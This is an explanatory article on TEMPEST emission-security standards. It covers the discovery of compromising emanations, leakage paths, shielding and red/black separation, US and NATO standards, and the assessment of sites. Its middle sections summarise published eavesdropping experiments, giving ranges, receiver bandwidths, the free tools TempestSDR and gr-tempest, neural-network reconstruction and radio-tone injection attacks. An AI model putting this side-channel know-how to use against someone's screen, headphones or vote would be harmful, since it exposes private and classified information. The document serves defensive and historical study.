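# TEMPEST and emission security standards for protecting classified equipment

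## What compromising emanations are and how the military discovered them

TEMPEST is the code name for the study and control of compromising emanations, unintentional signals that can reveal the information electronic equipment is processing. The word, which is not an acronym, began as a US military cover name in the 1950s and now also refers to a family of standards. The United States, NATO and national authorities such as Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) use these standards to test equipment, rate buildings and lay out cables wherever people handle classified information electronically. The protective measures are called emission security, or EMSEC. The emission limits are still secret, so public knowledge comes from declassified American documents, BSI publications and open research.

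A circuit that switches a current produces a changing electromagnetic field, and some of the energy escapes through the air or along nearby wires. Usually this is just noise, but it becomes compromising when it varies with the data, so that somebody who records it can recover the data. The *compromising emanations* entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reproduced from a 2022 government glossary, defines them as unintentional signals that would disclose the information if someone intercepted and analysed them.

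Engineers also limit stray emissions to prevent interference. Interference rules, such as Part 15 of the US Federal Communications Commission's regulations, cap the strength of emissions so that a computer doesn't disrupt the neighbours' radio reception. They don't cover what information the emissions carry. An electric drill can drown out a radio while revealing only that someone is drilling, whereas a keyboard can easily pass an interference test and still emit a faint pulse that differs from key to key. Passing such a test is therefore poor evidence that a machine doesn't leak information. Compromising signals "need not be of great magnitude", according to *RED/BLACK Installation Guidance* (1995), a manual from NSTISSC, the committee that then set US rules for protecting national security systems. The manual was once for official use only but has since been released.

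### Red, black and inspectable space

The same manual distinguishes between red and black equipment, as do all the later standards. Red equipment and lines carry unencrypted classified information, while black ones carry only unclassified or encrypted information. An encryption device takes in red signals and puts out black ones. Installers separate red and black physically, so that a red signal doesn't jump to a black cable, and electrically, so that a red wire leads only to another red device or to an encryptor. Without enough separation, a black telephone line could pick up a signal from a nearby red cable and carry it out of the building.

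The other idea is inspectable space, the three-dimensional space around the equipment in which eavesdropping is impractical, or in which the owner has legal authority to find and remove an eavesdropper's device. NIST's entry for *zone of control* gives almost the same definition, taken from the 2022 glossary, and German rules use the term controlled area. Inspectable space need not end at a fence. A base commander can search a van parked 100 metres from the computer room, but a firm with one floor of a shared office tower can't search the tenants upstairs, so its inspectable space may end at the ceiling.

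### The decibel

Engineers in this field measure signals in decibels (dB), which express ratios. For power, the number of decibels is 10 × log₁₀(P₁/P₂), so a tenfold ratio is 10 dB and a millionfold ratio is 60 dB. Power is proportional to the square of voltage or field strength, so the formula for those is 20 × log₁₀(E₁/E₂). Cutting a field to a tenth is a loss of 20 dB, and halving it is a loss of about 6 dB.

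Losses measured in decibels add. If a wall takes 15 dB off a signal and a metal cabinet takes off another 30, together they take off about 45. Distance also causes a loss that can be measured in decibels. In open air, well away from the source, field strength is inversely proportional to distance, so an eavesdropper who stands twice as far away loses 6 dB, and one who stands ten times as far away loses 20 dB, the same as from a wall that weakens the signal by 20 dB.

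### The Bell Telephone mixer

The US military discovered the problem by accident in 1943. The best-known account is *TEMPEST*, a 1972 article in the classified journal of the National Security Agency (NSA), which had released a censored version of the article by 2008. Schneier's *The Discovery of TEMPEST* (2009) names Jeffrey Friedman as the article's author. David Boak gives a longer account in his lectures for NSA staff, which date from 1966 and which he revised in 1973. Whole paragraphs of the two texts match almost word for word, so they count as one source, though Boak adds that Bell had handed over some of its wartime records.

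During World War II, the Army and Navy enciphered their teletype traffic with the 131-B2, a mixing device supplied by Bell Telephone. A teletypewriter represents each character as five on-or-off elements. The mixer combined these with five elements of key, either from a one-time tape or from a machine called SIGTOT, and sent the result down the line. If the key tape is random and never reused, the text on the line is unbreakable. But the mixer had to handle the plain text to encipher it, and it did so with relays, which are switches that an electromagnet opens and closes.

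A researcher in a Bell laboratory noticed that each time one of these mixers stepped, a spike appeared on an oscilloscope in a distant part of the lab. He looked more closely and found he could read the message from the spikes. Crypto Museum's *TEMPEST*, a page from an online collection on cipher machines, explains that the five relays for a character didn't all operate at the same instant, so each left its own mark and an observer could reassemble the character from them. The strength of the cipher made no difference because the leak came from the text before encipherment.

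Bell reported the pips to the Army's Signal Corps, which doubted that anyone could exploit such tiny signals outside a laboratory and asked for proof. Bell's engineers set up in a building on Varick Street in New York, about 80 feet (24 metres) across the road from a Signal Corps cipher centre. They recorded signals for about an hour and, three or four hours later, produced roughly 75% of the plain text that the centre had been processing. NSA wrote in 1972 that this speed had rarely been equalled.

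That persuaded the Signal Corps to pay for a fix. Within about six months, Bell had identified three ways the signal escaped (through space, along wires and as a magnetic field) and suggested ways to suppress it. It then built a modified mixer, the 131-A-1, with shielding and filters. The Signal Corps turned it down. To contain the signals, Bell had more or less encased the machine, which trapped heat, made maintenance very hard and got between the operators and the controls. The modification also required shipping every mixer back to be rebuilt, but the Army had hoped for a kit it could send to the field.

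Commanders instead got a warning and advice to control a zone about 100 feet in diameter around their communications centres. That zone extended only about 50 feet from its middle, less than the 80 feet from which Bell's engineers had just read the traffic.

### Rediscovery and the 200-foot rule

After the war, the people who had worked on the problem went home and the files were lost or destroyed. In 1951 the CIA rediscovered the leak while working with the same 131-B2. It told the Armed Forces Security Agency, the NSA's predecessor, that it had read plain text about a quarter of a mile (400 metres) down the signal line. Filters were installed on the power and signal lines at once. They worked fairly well against signals travelling along the wires but did nothing about radiation through the air.

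The agency sent a letter to all US signals intelligence sites offering three options. A site could control a zone 200 feet (61 metres) in every direction around its cipher centre. It could run at least ten teletypewriters at once, in the hope that an eavesdropper couldn't separate their signals. Or it could get a waiver on grounds of operational necessity.

NSA admits that the 200-foot figure was "quite arbitrary" and not based on measurement. It was the largest zone that officials thought most stations could manage. They also knew that signals would be very difficult to read from that far away with the instruments of the time, but this justification weakens as instruments improve.

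The 200-foot estimate first failed when the equipment changed. Around 1960, US intelligence agencies wanted to adopt a new class of automatic typewriter, modelled on the Flexowriter, for getting data in and out of computers. Boak's NSA lectures say that ordinary teletypewriters and mixers were hard to exploit much beyond 200 feet, so the estimate had been reasonable for those machines. But testers could read Flexowriters at 3,200 feet (975 metres), and typically at more than 1,000 feet even in electrically noisy surroundings. A safe distance depends on the machine as well as the site, and later standards rate the two separately.

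### The paths

The rediscovery prompted the agency to examine its other cipher machines, and everything it tested radiated. By the mid-1950s its engineers had identified five ways information could leak.

The signal Bell saw on the oscilloscope had radiated through space. NSA put the reach of such radiation at half a mile or more in some cases. Conduction could carry a signal further, a mile or more, because the energy follows a wire instead of spreading out. The wire doesn't have to be part of the equipment. Telephone lines, power lines and water pipes all pick up signals from nearby machines. A pipe, duct or wire that happens to carry such a signal out of the protected space is called a fortuitous conductor.

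Nearly every circuit produces magnetic fields. Unlike conducted signals, they are very hard to suppress but fade quickly with distance. According to the NSA lectures, even strong ones disappear within about 30 feet (9 metres). They matter when an eavesdropper can get into the next room.

Power-line modulation was discovered in rotor machines, which encipher by turning a set of wired wheels. The voltage on the supply line varied slightly with the number of rotors moving. These variations expose the internal workings of the cipher, even if they do not directly reveal the message. That may be worse, since an enemy who can reconstruct the key can read everybody's messages.

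Sound was the fifth. A sheet of paper between a keyboard and the microphone was usually enough to spoil the recording. A directional microphone could work from hundreds of feet, but only with a clear line of sight. Eavesdropping was easier from inside the room. In one test, staff put a small cipher keyboard a few feet from a telephone handset at Fort Meade in Maryland and recorded from another handset about 25 miles away. Each key had its own recognisable sound, even after the telephone system had encrypted and decrypted the call. They also found that acoustic tiles help the eavesdropper by removing echoes that would have blurred the recording.

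Besides these five phenomena, the 1972 article has headings for "Seismics", "Flooding" and "Anomalies", but the text beneath them is blacked out. Boak counts eight main phenomena and about half a dozen lesser ones. The public version of his lectures explains the anomalies. The fear was that enciphered radio transmissions might carry traces of the plain text, as slight irregularities in their timing or shape, which an enemy could extract in a laboratory thousands of miles away. To check, NSA stations collected samples of American transmissions for several years, and Boak reports no proven case of real traffic being compromised this way.

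### The remedies

Bell had proposed shielding, filtering and masking. Crypto Museum lists these remedies today, along with a controlled zone around the equipment. Shielding surrounds the source with metal to stop radiated signals and magnetic fields. Filters on power and signal lines block frequencies that the lines don't need to carry. Masking adds electrical noise or other machines' signals to hide the compromising signal. The controlled zone keeps eavesdroppers far enough away that the signal fades before it reaches them.

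All of them ran into trouble, and Boak's NSA lectures explain why. The emanations turned up across an enormous range of frequencies, from nearly direct current upwards. Five copies of one machine could radiate at five different sets of frequencies, and a single machine could change from day to day as the humidity shifted or its contacts wore. A shield or filter had to cope with all of it, so filters became big, heavy and expensive. On a signal line there was a further puzzle, because the filter had to pass the legitimate cipher signal and stop the compromising one mixed in with it. Masking needed a noise source that covered the whole spectrum, and the officials who managed radio frequencies disliked a device that put herringbone patterns on nearby televisions and might interrupt aircraft beacons. (The ten-teletype rule was the cheap version. It has a descendant in the present-day argument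 that thousands of AI processors running side by side hide one another.)

Engineers also altered teletypewriters so that all five relays fired together and produced one spike instead of five, but the size of the spike still changed with the character, and analysts could still read it quickly. They tried hydraulics and a ten-wire circuit that balanced every signal against its opposite. The circuit worked in principle, but nobody could keep it in balance.

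Reducing the signal at its source finally worked. In late 1956 the Naval Research Laboratory built a device that ran the critical components at one or two volts instead of 60 or 120, and with far less current. NSA copied the circuit, added modest shielding and filtering, and found that signals that had been theoretically exploitable at half a mile were now undetectable beyond 20 feet (6 metres). These figures are roughly consistent. The voltage drop corresponds to a reduction of between 30 and 42 dB, and the drop in range from half a mile to 20 feet, a factor of 132, corresponds to about 42 dB by the open-air rule. This check is crude because the open-air rule breaks down close to the source.

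Communications staff feared that low voltages would make their equipment unreliable, so NSA made low-voltage operation a switchable option on its new cipher machines. Almost all installations went in without full suppression, including the network for the most urgent intelligence reports, which NSA controlled more than any other network.

### Signs that others were listening

It is harder to establish whether foreign services exploited any of this. In 1962 an officer at a small US intelligence post in Japan was on a routine check of the 200-foot zone when he found a dipole antenna hidden under the eaves of a hospital about 100 feet away, across the street. The Japanese government controlled the hospital building, and wires ran from the antenna through a cinder-block wall. The many television aerials on the roof all pointed towards Tokyo except one, which pointed at the American cipher centre.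 The hidden antenna was gone by the next day, and nobody ever examined it.

In 1964 searchers found more than 40 microphones in the US embassy in Moscow. The press focused on the conversations they might have picked up, but NSA was more concerned about other finds, especially a large metal grid in the concrete ceiling over the State Department's communications area, with a wire leading away from it. Similar reports from Eastern Europe dated back to 1953. In 1954 the Soviet Union had also published standards for suppressing radio interference that were much stricter for teletypewriters than for industrial motors or medical heating machines, although teletypewriters produced much less interference. The difference makes little sense as interference control, but it would make sense if Soviet officials were worried that teletypewriter emissions could reveal information.

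None of this proves that anyone read American traffic. The official NSA history, Johnson's *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989*, makes stronger claims than the earlier texts. Johnson writes that the Germans had understood the technique during the war, that the Soviet Union was using it by the 1950s, and that there was hard evidence of a large Soviet lead. Censors removed much of the surrounding detail, so outsiders can't check these claims. Boak, more cautiously, thought that a very few US installations were probably under attack in the early 1970s, and that any success was fragmentary, costly and risky, because an enemy had easier ways to get the same information. After the microphones were found in Moscow, the NSA reported that cipher operations there had been safe because they were already inside shielded rooms.

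He was less relaxed in a 1981 sequel. Computer screens had arrived and radiated strongly, and testers could now show a sceptical administrator a legible copy of his own display, recovered in real time from hundreds of yards away. About 250 people in NSA and the armed services were working on TEMPEST, and the NSA text predicts that the problem will last "as long as current flows". All this was secret, and the public heard of it four years later, when the Dutch engineer Wim van Eck published his own demonstration.

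### From the early rules to the present standards

The letter with the 200-foot rule applied only to signals intelligence sites. In 1958 the US military adopted a joint policy that set the normal limit of control at 50 feet, a figure Boak again calls somewhat arbitrary. The policy also set out how engineers should test against that limit. The test document, NAG-1, contained a set of curves, and a machine whose emissions rose above them needed more suppression. Canada and Britain adopted the policy in 1959. In December 1964 US Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara signed the directive that put into effect a national version, which also bound civilian agencies.

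From there, the documents divide by subject. Each row below lists them from oldest to newest, and the NATO column shows their counterparts in the earlier AMSG series and the SDIP series that replaced it.

| Subject | US documents | NATO counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Testing equipment | NAG-1 (1958), reissued as FS-222; NACSEM 5100 (1970); NSTISSAM TEMPEST/1-92 | AMSG series, then SDIP-27 |
| Rating buildings | NSTISSAM TEMPEST/2-92 | AMSG series, then SDIP-28 |
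| Installing equipment and cables | DCA Circular 300-175-1 (1969); MIL-HDBK-232 (1972); NACSIM 5203 (1982); NSTISSAM TEMPEST/2-95; CNSSAM TEMPEST/01-13 | AMSG series, then SDIP-29 |

SDIP-27 sorts equipment into levels A, B and C. The US technical documents fall under a national policy, number 300, and an instruction on countermeasures for facilities, number 7000. The present versions of both date from 2004, and a current defence checklist, STIG Viewer's *TEMPEST Countermeasures* (2026), still cites them.

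The limit curves have stayed secret in every successive standard. Cryptome, a website that collects government documents, hosts the declassified text of the 1992 laboratory standard. The censor blacked out even some of the section titles in the standard's chapter on limits.

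## What public experiments have recovered, from van Eck in 1985 to 2026

Most published eavesdropping experiments target screens, which are about the easiest equipment to read from a distance.

### Why video leaks so readably

A graphics chip sends the whole picture to the display 60 to 85 times a second, even if nothing has changed, so a page of text left on the screen for ten seconds is sent at least 600 times. The Cambridge computer scientist Markus Kuhn explains in *Eavesdropping attacks on computer displays* (2006) that an eavesdropper can record many of these frames and average them. Averaging preserves the unchanged picture, while random noise partly cancels out. Averaging N frames improves the ratio of signal power to noise power by a factor of N. Sixteen frames therefore gain about 12 dB, the same improvement as moving the antenna to a quarter of the distance in open air.

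The timing is predictable too. A display draws its pixels row by row, with some blank ones at the edges for synchronisation. The pixel rate, counting the blank ones, is the number of pixels per line times the number of lines per frame times the number of frames per second. *On the Possibilities of Reconstructing Images of Textual Documents* (2026) gives the figures for a common monitor setting, 1920 × 1080 at 60 frames a second. The full frame is 2200 × 1125 with blank pixels, so the rate is 148.5 million pixels a second. Manufacturers keep to published lists of such settings, so an eavesdropper has only a limited number to try. Copies of the signal also appear around multiples of the pixel rate, and the eavesdropper can choose one where there is little interference.

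A roomful of similar computers gives less protection against eavesdropping than one might expect. To get a stable image, the eavesdropper must match the target's frame rate to seven or eight digits. If the receiver's line frequency is off by one part in a million, the picture slides sideways by about 60 pixels a second. No two clock crystals match that closely, so when the receiver is locked to one computer, the picture from an identical model beside it keeps drifting and averages out to a grey blur.

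The main technical requirement is bandwidth, the width of the spectrum a receiver takes in at once. The shortest pulse a receiver can resolve lasts roughly the inverse of its bandwidth, so separating individual pixels takes at least 20 to 50 MHz. A television set has a bandwidth of 6 to 8 MHz, so it blurs neighbouring pixels together. Text often remains readable because letters are identified mostly by their vertical edges, where the signal jumps. Photographs have smoother edges and are much harder to make out.

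### Van Eck's television set

In *Electromagnetic Radiation from Video Display Units* (1985), Wim van Eck, of the research laboratories of the Dutch post and telephone company PTT, showed that a television could be used to read the screen of a cathode-ray terminal from its radiation. The terminal amplifies its video signal to several hundred volts, and the resulting radiation closely resembles a television broadcast. It lacks only usable synchronisation pulses, which mark where each line and frame begins. Van Eck supplied these pulses with an add-on that cost about $15 and that he thought any electronics amateur could design and build in a few days.

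With a simple antenna, van Eck got a clear picture at about 50 metres from terminals in plastic cases and about 10 metres from those in metal ones. He also estimates maximum ranges of 1 km for plastic cases and 200 metres for metal ones. These estimates allow 10 dB for a directional antenna, 3 dB for helpful reflections and an unstated amount because the terminals radiated most strongly between the television bands, where his set couldn't tune. A twentyfold increase in distance weakens the signal by 26 dB, so the unstated allowance must be about 13 dB. That is possible, since he had measured resonances 15 dB above neighbouring frequencies, but he doesn't report receiving a picture at 1 km.

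The eavesdropper needed almost no prior knowledge, because he could adjust the line and frame frequencies until the picture stood still. The 50-metre figure comes from a test site, where conditions are easier than on a city street. Van Eck then parked a car containing the equipment outside a building where someone was using a word processor, and photographed the result on his television. The photographs convinced the sceptics at the PTT. In February 1985 he repeated the exercise in London with the BBC, using a van with a 10-metre mast. Many people watched in daylight, and nobody asked what the crew was doing. He withheld the data they picked up, so readers can't judge how much of it was legible.

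Van Eck's 1985 findings surprised civilians, who had generally believed that only professionals with very sophisticated equipment could eavesdrop on a terminal's screen. Businesses had therefore left their terminals unprotected. The findings would not have surprised NSA, which had shown administrators copies of their own screens by 1981. Some people had even eavesdropped by accident, and had complained to the PTT's radio control service that their televisions were showing the screens of a nearby travel agency. None of the terminals van Eck tested exceeded the interference limits then under discussion.

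He also looked at hiding one terminal among many, the idea behind the old ten-teletypewriter rule. His experiments suggested this would not work, because each terminal radiated most strongly at its own resonant frequencies, even among terminals of the same type, so a listener could tune to one and exclude the others. He preferred to draw the lines of the picture in a scrambled order that changed with a key, which would cost about $20 a terminal. Full shielding could double or triple a terminal's price.

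### Flat panels and digital cables

Kuhn's *Electromagnetic Eavesdropping Risks of Flat-Panel Displays* (2004) found that some flat panels were at least as easy to read as cathode-ray tubes, although their low voltages and lack of an electron beam had seemed likely to end the problem. His first target was a Toshiba laptop with an 800 × 600 display. From 3 metres away in the same room, text stood out in a single frame without averaging. With the antenna in another office 10 metres away, behind three plasterboard walls, a recording of 160 milliseconds, or 12 frames, gave an easily readable window of text. The receiver was tuned to 350 MHz with a bandwidth of 50 MHz.

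The field was 18 dB weaker at the second position. Distance accounts for about 10 dB of that, so each wall reduced the field by only 2 or 3 dB. Kuhn estimated the laptop's effective radiated power at about 150 billionths of a watt.

The signal came from the cable through the hinge, in which twisted pairs of wire about 30 cm long carried the pixels as a rapid stream of bits. The display panel itself gave off nothing significant. Kuhn also tested a desktop monitor on a DVI cable, a digital link that uses the same encoding as most HDMI, and again read text at 3 metres, this time with bandwidths of 50 and 100 MHz. The encoding reduces the number of voltage changes on the wire, which made the signal worse for the eavesdropper but did not hide it. Text was clearest in a pair of colours that Kuhn had picked for maximum contrast in the radio signal. Ordinary black on white was considerably weaker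 or showed up well only at another frequency. Filling the less significant bits of each colour with random values made the text unreadable to the receiver.

These conditions were fairly realistic in one respect, because Kuhn worked in an unshielded office building with over a hundred other computers running. He needed only a rough frame rate in advance and calculated the exact one from the recording, although he sometimes had to correct the result by hand. But his receiver was built for TEMPEST testing, and the image on the screen did not change. He later used such measurements to propose emission limits for civilian equipment.

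Two years later, Kuhn had less control over the setting at the CeBIT trade fair. His *Video eavesdropping demo at CeBIT 2006* describes picking up emissions from a flat-panel PC on another exhibitor's stand about 25 metres away, among many hundreds of computers in the same hall. The PC's PowerPoint presentation was clearly readable, though slides tend to have large lettering. The longest range in these flat-panel experiments comes from Belgian research and appears in the title of De Meulemeester's conference paper, *Eavesdropping a (Ultra-)High-Definition Video Display from an 80 Meter Distance* (2020). The Belgian defence ministry funded De Meulemeester's earlier study of DVI and HDMI emanations (2019).

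### Software radio and neural networks, up to 2024

Laboratory receivers like Kuhn's are heavy and expensive. He predicted in 2006 that hobbyists would soon have the same abilities, and software-defined radio has largely proved him right. Such a radio digitises part of the spectrum, and an ordinary computer does the rest of the processing. In *Improved Video Eavesdropping using Pixel Clock Tracking and Complex-Domain Averaging*, O'Connell and Kuhn used one to turn the emissions of a Raspberry Pi's HDMI cable into live video. Their receiver captured a bandwidth of only 16 MHz, but they kept the signal's phase, which earlier set-ups had discarded. Two free programs, TempestSDR and gr-tempest, now do the basic processing for anyone with a suitable radio.

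Mid-priced radios recover only poor pictures from HDMI. HDMI turns each 8-bit colour value into 10 bits and sends them one after another, so the bit rate is ten times the pixel rate. Each bit travels as opposite voltages on two wires. Their fields largely cancel, and only the remainder left by small mismatches between the wires escapes. These radios take at most tens of millions of samples a second, so each sample blends dozens of bits. An eavesdropper therefore can't recover the individual bits and can only estimate which picture most plausibly produced the signal.

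Fernández, Martínez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep-TEMPEST*, trained a neural network to make that guess. Their target was a monitor showing web pages and documents at 1600 × 900. They ran text-recognition software on both the original and the recovered image and counted the characters that differed. With gr-tempest alone, 92.2% of characters were wrong. A network trained on 882 real recordings reduced this to 35.3%, and training first on simulated signals and then on the real ones reduced it to 29.8%. With simulation and only a tenth of the real recordings, the error rate was 35.0%, so an attacker could do most of the preparation without going near a target. Discarding the phase raised the error rate of the network trained only on real recordings to 43.6%.

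The team placed the antenna "somewhat close to the cable" and gives no distance, so the experiment wasn't a test of range. They also trained and tested the network on the same kind of screen at the same resolution. When they tried it on a display set to 1280 × 720, it got half the characters in their example wrong. An attacker would therefore want to know the resolution beforehand or train for several, though one common version of HDMI allows only 64 settings.

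The effect of a 30% error rate also depends on the text. A reader can fill in most of the gaps in ordinary prose, but not in a random password. If errors fell independently, an eight-character password would come out entirely right about 6% of the time (0.7⁸). The network was also less accurate on Greek letters and other rare symbols, because its training data contained few of them.

### A Brazilian voting screen, 2026

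The newest screen experiments come from a group centred on the Federal University of Technology in Paraná, Brazil, which has spent 2026 investigating whether someone in the next room could read a vote. Teodoro, Vieira and Queiroz (2026), in *Demo*, used an ordinary monitor rather than a real voting machine. They set it to the resolution of Brazil's voting machine and displayed the official voting interface on it, then picked up the image through a masonry wall with a software radio, a household television antenna and gr-tempest.

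Brazil's electoral authority publishes the voting machine's screen specifications for manufacturers and its interface for voters to practise on, so an eavesdropper can know both in advance. The rules forbid other electronic devices in the polling station, which reduces interference, and the screen shows a few large items in high contrast. Isaluski, Teodoro and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Frame Rate Estimation in Electromagnetic Side-Channel Attacks on Public Systems*, found that knowing the resolution left only four likely frame rates and cut the time to identify the right one from 0.67 to 0.30 seconds. The antenna in that test was about 20 cm from the monitor.

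The other distances are short too. Hyeda, Cardoso and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinated Electromagnetic Side-Channel Attacks for Voter-Ballot Linking*, reconstructed the displayed vote live through a wall at about 45 cm, after searching for a usable frequency for about ten seconds. They propose linking the vote to a name through an accomplice who watches the door and reports who enters the booth, but they tested only the radio part. Brito, Teodoro and colleagues (2026), in *Do Electromagnetic Side-Channel Attacks Threaten Electronic Polling Stations?*, read the candidate's number at about 1 metre through a masonry wall, and at under half a metre with nothing in the way. They got no intelligible picture at greater distances or through more walls.

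The experiment doesn't show that Brazilian votes are exposed. Official requirements for the newer machines call for enough attenuation to make eavesdropping infeasible beyond half a metre, and a test on an ordinary monitor can't show whether the machines meet them. Hyeda and colleagues write that they haven't established a weakness in the official machines. Reading a two-digit number in large type is also far easier than reading a page. However, earlier researchers did pick up signals revealing voters' choices from a real Dutch machine, and 1 metre is not a physical limit. Kuhn managed 10 metres with a better receiver, and the Brazilian group didn't use a neural network to clean up its images.

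### Making a device leak, 2026

Kuhn's 2006 survey also mentions researchers who extracted secret parameters from an encryption accelerator inside a server, using an antenna 5 metres away. But passive listening works badly for slow signals. The audio signal in a headphone wire, for example, varies at less than 20,000 cycles a second, and the wiring of a small device is far too short to radiate well at such low frequencies.

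Yan, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Injected and Leaked*, a paper from the USENIX Security conference, got round this by transmitting a steady radio tone at the device. The wiring picks up the tone and carries it into a component such as an amplifier, whose output isn't exactly proportional to its input. If s is the secret signal and c the injected tone, the output contains a small term in (s + c)², and multiplying that out gives 2sc. This product is the radio tone with its strength rising and falling in step with the secret, just as an AM station carries speech. It radiates as easily as the tone did, and a second antenna picks it up. (The censored "Flooding" section of NSA's 1972 article may concern something similar.)

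The team tested 11 household and office devices, none of them screens. The table gives the maximum range for each with the basic transmitter.

| Target | What the signal reveals | Maximum range |
|---|---|---|
| Sony wired headphones on a Dell laptop | Audio | 5 m |
| Sony wired headphones on a MacBook | Audio | 4 m |
| Apple earbuds on an iPhone | Audio | 1 m |
| UGreen wireless headphones | Audio | 6 m |
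| Philips wireless headphones | Audio | 6 m |
| HP wireless headphones | Audio | 4 m |
| Flyingvoice desk phone | Audio | 3 m |
| OIDIRE fan | Speed setting | 6 m |
| Xiaomi fan | Speed setting | 4 m |
| Jingzao lamp | Brightness | 3 m |
| Xiaomi lamp | Brightness | 3 m |

These ranges are generous because Yan and colleagues define the maximum as the distance at which they could still detect the leakage in 5 of 30 trials. They also tested the audio devices with a single continuous tone, and speech is harder to recover. With the UGreen headphones, they recovered about 94% of the words at half a metre with the antennas at the best angle, but only 4.4% at 5 metres. With the headphones playing at 65 dB, a typical level for a private business call, they got roughly 22% of the words wrong. They also recovered intelligible speech from an adjoining hotel room and meeting room, through 30 cm of concrete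 and at a distance of just over 1 metre.

The paper's headline range of 30 metres required a power amplifier, which raised the transmitted power from about 60 milliwatts to 10 watts. Range increases slowly with power because the signal weakens on the way out and again on the way back. By the paper's formula, the amplifier should extend the range from 6 metres to about 21, so the measured result is somewhat better than the theory predicts. Microphones are much harder targets than headphones because their signals are a few thousandths of a volt rather than a volt or two, and the team could read them from only about 30 cm.

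The attacker has to know the model of the device and practise on a similar one to find the frequencies at which it responds. The team tried three UGreen headphones of the same model, and the settings for any one of them worked on the other two, so an attacker may not need access to the target's own device beforehand.

With the transmitter off, Yan and colleagues swept the spectrum up to 2 GHz around four common types of component and found no trace of the secret signals. A laboratory that only listened for emissions would therefore have passed all four. Defenders can look for the attacker's transmission, however, and the paper suggests monitoring for unexplained radio tones. The team also reduced the leakage from a USB speaker by 10.7 dB by replacing its parallel wires with a twisted pair.

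## Deciding whether a site needs protection

Nearly all electronic equipment leaks some emissions, but only some of it needs protection. Under the U.S. Air Force's *Emission Security* (1998), compromising emanations are a hazard only if someone could detect them beyond the inspectable space. A computer that is harmless in the middle of a large guarded base can be a hazard in a rented office, so someone has to assess the site before buying shielding.

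### What the reviewer considers

NSTISSC's *TEMPEST Countermeasures for Facilities* (1993), an earlier version of instruction 7000, sets out the American procedure. NSA released it with much of the text blacked out, but the list of factors is still readable. A reviewer weighs the site's location and physical control, the equipment's emissions, the volume and sensitivity of the information, and how soon that information loses its value. The reviewer considers cost when choosing a remedy.

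It makes sense to start with the information a system will process, because that may be enough to decide whether the site needs protection. In the Air Force, a system that won't process classified information normally needs no further assessment. For one that will, the reviewer estimates how many pages, messages or screens it handles at each level of classification, and how long they stay useful. A tactical order may lose its value within a day, while a war plan can stay valuable for years. Sensitive material also makes a foreign intelligence service more likely to target the site.

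The next question is who could get close to the site. The 1993 instruction sorts places outside the United States into high, medium and low threat environments. Censors removed most of the definitions, but some of the consequences are legible. In a high-threat environment, reviewers look at everything, even equipment that handles nothing classified. In a low-threat environment, they look at top secret processing, but at secret processing only under certain conditions. One condition is that the site lies within 200 metres of some presence of a listed country, though the exact wording is missing. Location still matters in the Defense Department checklist on STIG Viewer, dated June 2026, which applies TEMPEST considerations to every overseas location but only to selected ones in the continental United States.

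The owner's control of the surrounding space can offset a bad location. Reviewers ask about guards, patrols, badges, parking, cleaners and vending-machine staff, and about who has authority to remove a suspicious person. The Department of Defense's *Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI) Administrative Security Manual* (2012) gives specific distances for ships. If the equipment is properly installed, the hull can serve as the inspectable space in open water. In a US port, this holds only if no foreign vessel is within 100 metres, and in a foreign port, only if no foreign vessel or foreign-controlled building is within 200 metres.

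The reviewer then considers what the equipment emits, using test results from the site or a general profile of that type of machine. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) may require measurements if the owner controls little space or plans to use equipment that radiates strongly.

The reviewer chooses a countermeasure only after this assessment. It should be the most cost-effective one that keeps the emanations inside the inspectable space, and it need not eliminate them. Often nothing needs to be added. The defence manual covers SCIFs, the rooms where staff handle the most closely held intelligence. Those on military bases in the United States normally need only their inspectable space and the separation of red from black. SCIFs that are overseas, off base, close to a foreign organisation or sharing a wall, floor or ceiling with a non-government tenant will most likely need more.

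### Who decides, and who may spend

In the United States, a Certified TEMPEST Technical Authority (CTTA) judges whether a site needs protection. The CTTA is a government employee with at least three continuous years of TEMPEST experience, including a year evaluating working facilities. The CTTA conducts or validates the review, sets the limits of the inspectable space and recommends countermeasures to an official designated by the agency head.

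The CTTA also, in effect, controls spending on countermeasures. The Air Force requires a CTTA to validate every countermeasures review, citing the cost of countermeasures. The defence manual likewise forbids shielded rooms, suppressed equipment, filters and other potentially expensive measures in SCIFs without approval from DIA's security office, whose CTTA performs the reviews. The manual doesn't cover NSA or the agencies that run spy satellites and analyse their images, which have their own rules.

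A local commander can't easily skip the required countermeasures. In the Air Force, processing classified information without them is a reportable security incident unless the user has a waiver. A temporary waiver lasts a year and can be renewed twice. Only a CTTA can grant a permanent one, for reasons such as a very small volume of classified work or a disproportionate cost. The CTTA also has to review a SCIF's approval again if its owner adds red equipment or moves a transmitter, or if a foreign organisation moves in next door.

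New Zealand has a similar arrangement, but the conditions are different. *Emanation Security Threat Assessments* (2025), part of the security manual from GCSB, the country's signals intelligence agency, requires agencies to ask GCSB for help with a threat assessment when they take classified systems overseas. Within New Zealand, they must do so when there are radio transmitters in or beside a facility with classified systems. The public text doesn't explain the danger in detail, but Yan and colleagues' experiments suggest one possible mechanism, in which a radio signal enters a device and comes back out carrying secret information from it. New Zealand doesn't require TEMPEST tests for all the equipment in a secure facility, but it does require compliance with ordinary interference standards. GCSB also advises agencies to do the assessment early, because replacing cables in a finished building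 is expensive.

### Too much protection and too little

In January 1984 the US government issued secret guidance, NACSI 5004, on working out which countermeasures a site needed. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, then visited 23 military offices and 23 contractors to check whether they were following it. GAO's *DOD TEMPEST Protection* (1986) found that some sites were buying protection they hadn't shown they needed, while others had no protection and had not been evaluated.

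Nobody knew the total cost of TEMPEST protection, but estimates ran to hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The Air Force thought protection added about 25% to the price of equipment, while industry sources said it could more than double the price. Four Air Force locations required TEMPEST-approved equipment for all classified processing without checking whether it was necessary. Of ten Air Force TEMPEST officers, two had never obtained the 1984 guidance and four more were still following older, stricter rules. An Army officer who called the guidance "an excellent money-saving document" reported that another command had tried to keep units from finding out about it.

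Evaluating a site before building shielding could save a lot of money. One contractor had planned two shielded enclosures, but an evaluation showed that cheaper measures would be enough, saving an estimated $800,000. A military programme office told another contractor to build an enclosure that would have cost at least $500,000. The contractor objected, and an evaluation showed that about $90,000 of other measures would be adequate.

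An Air Force audit of 214 contractor systems found that most were processing classified information without the required TEMPEST inspection. Several military offices wrongly assumed that the Defense Investigative Service was setting the requirements for contractors. Most of its inspectors lacked the expertise to check those requirements, so they often just asked whether the contractor had a written plan. Two contractors had delayed countermeasures because they thought the government should pay for them.

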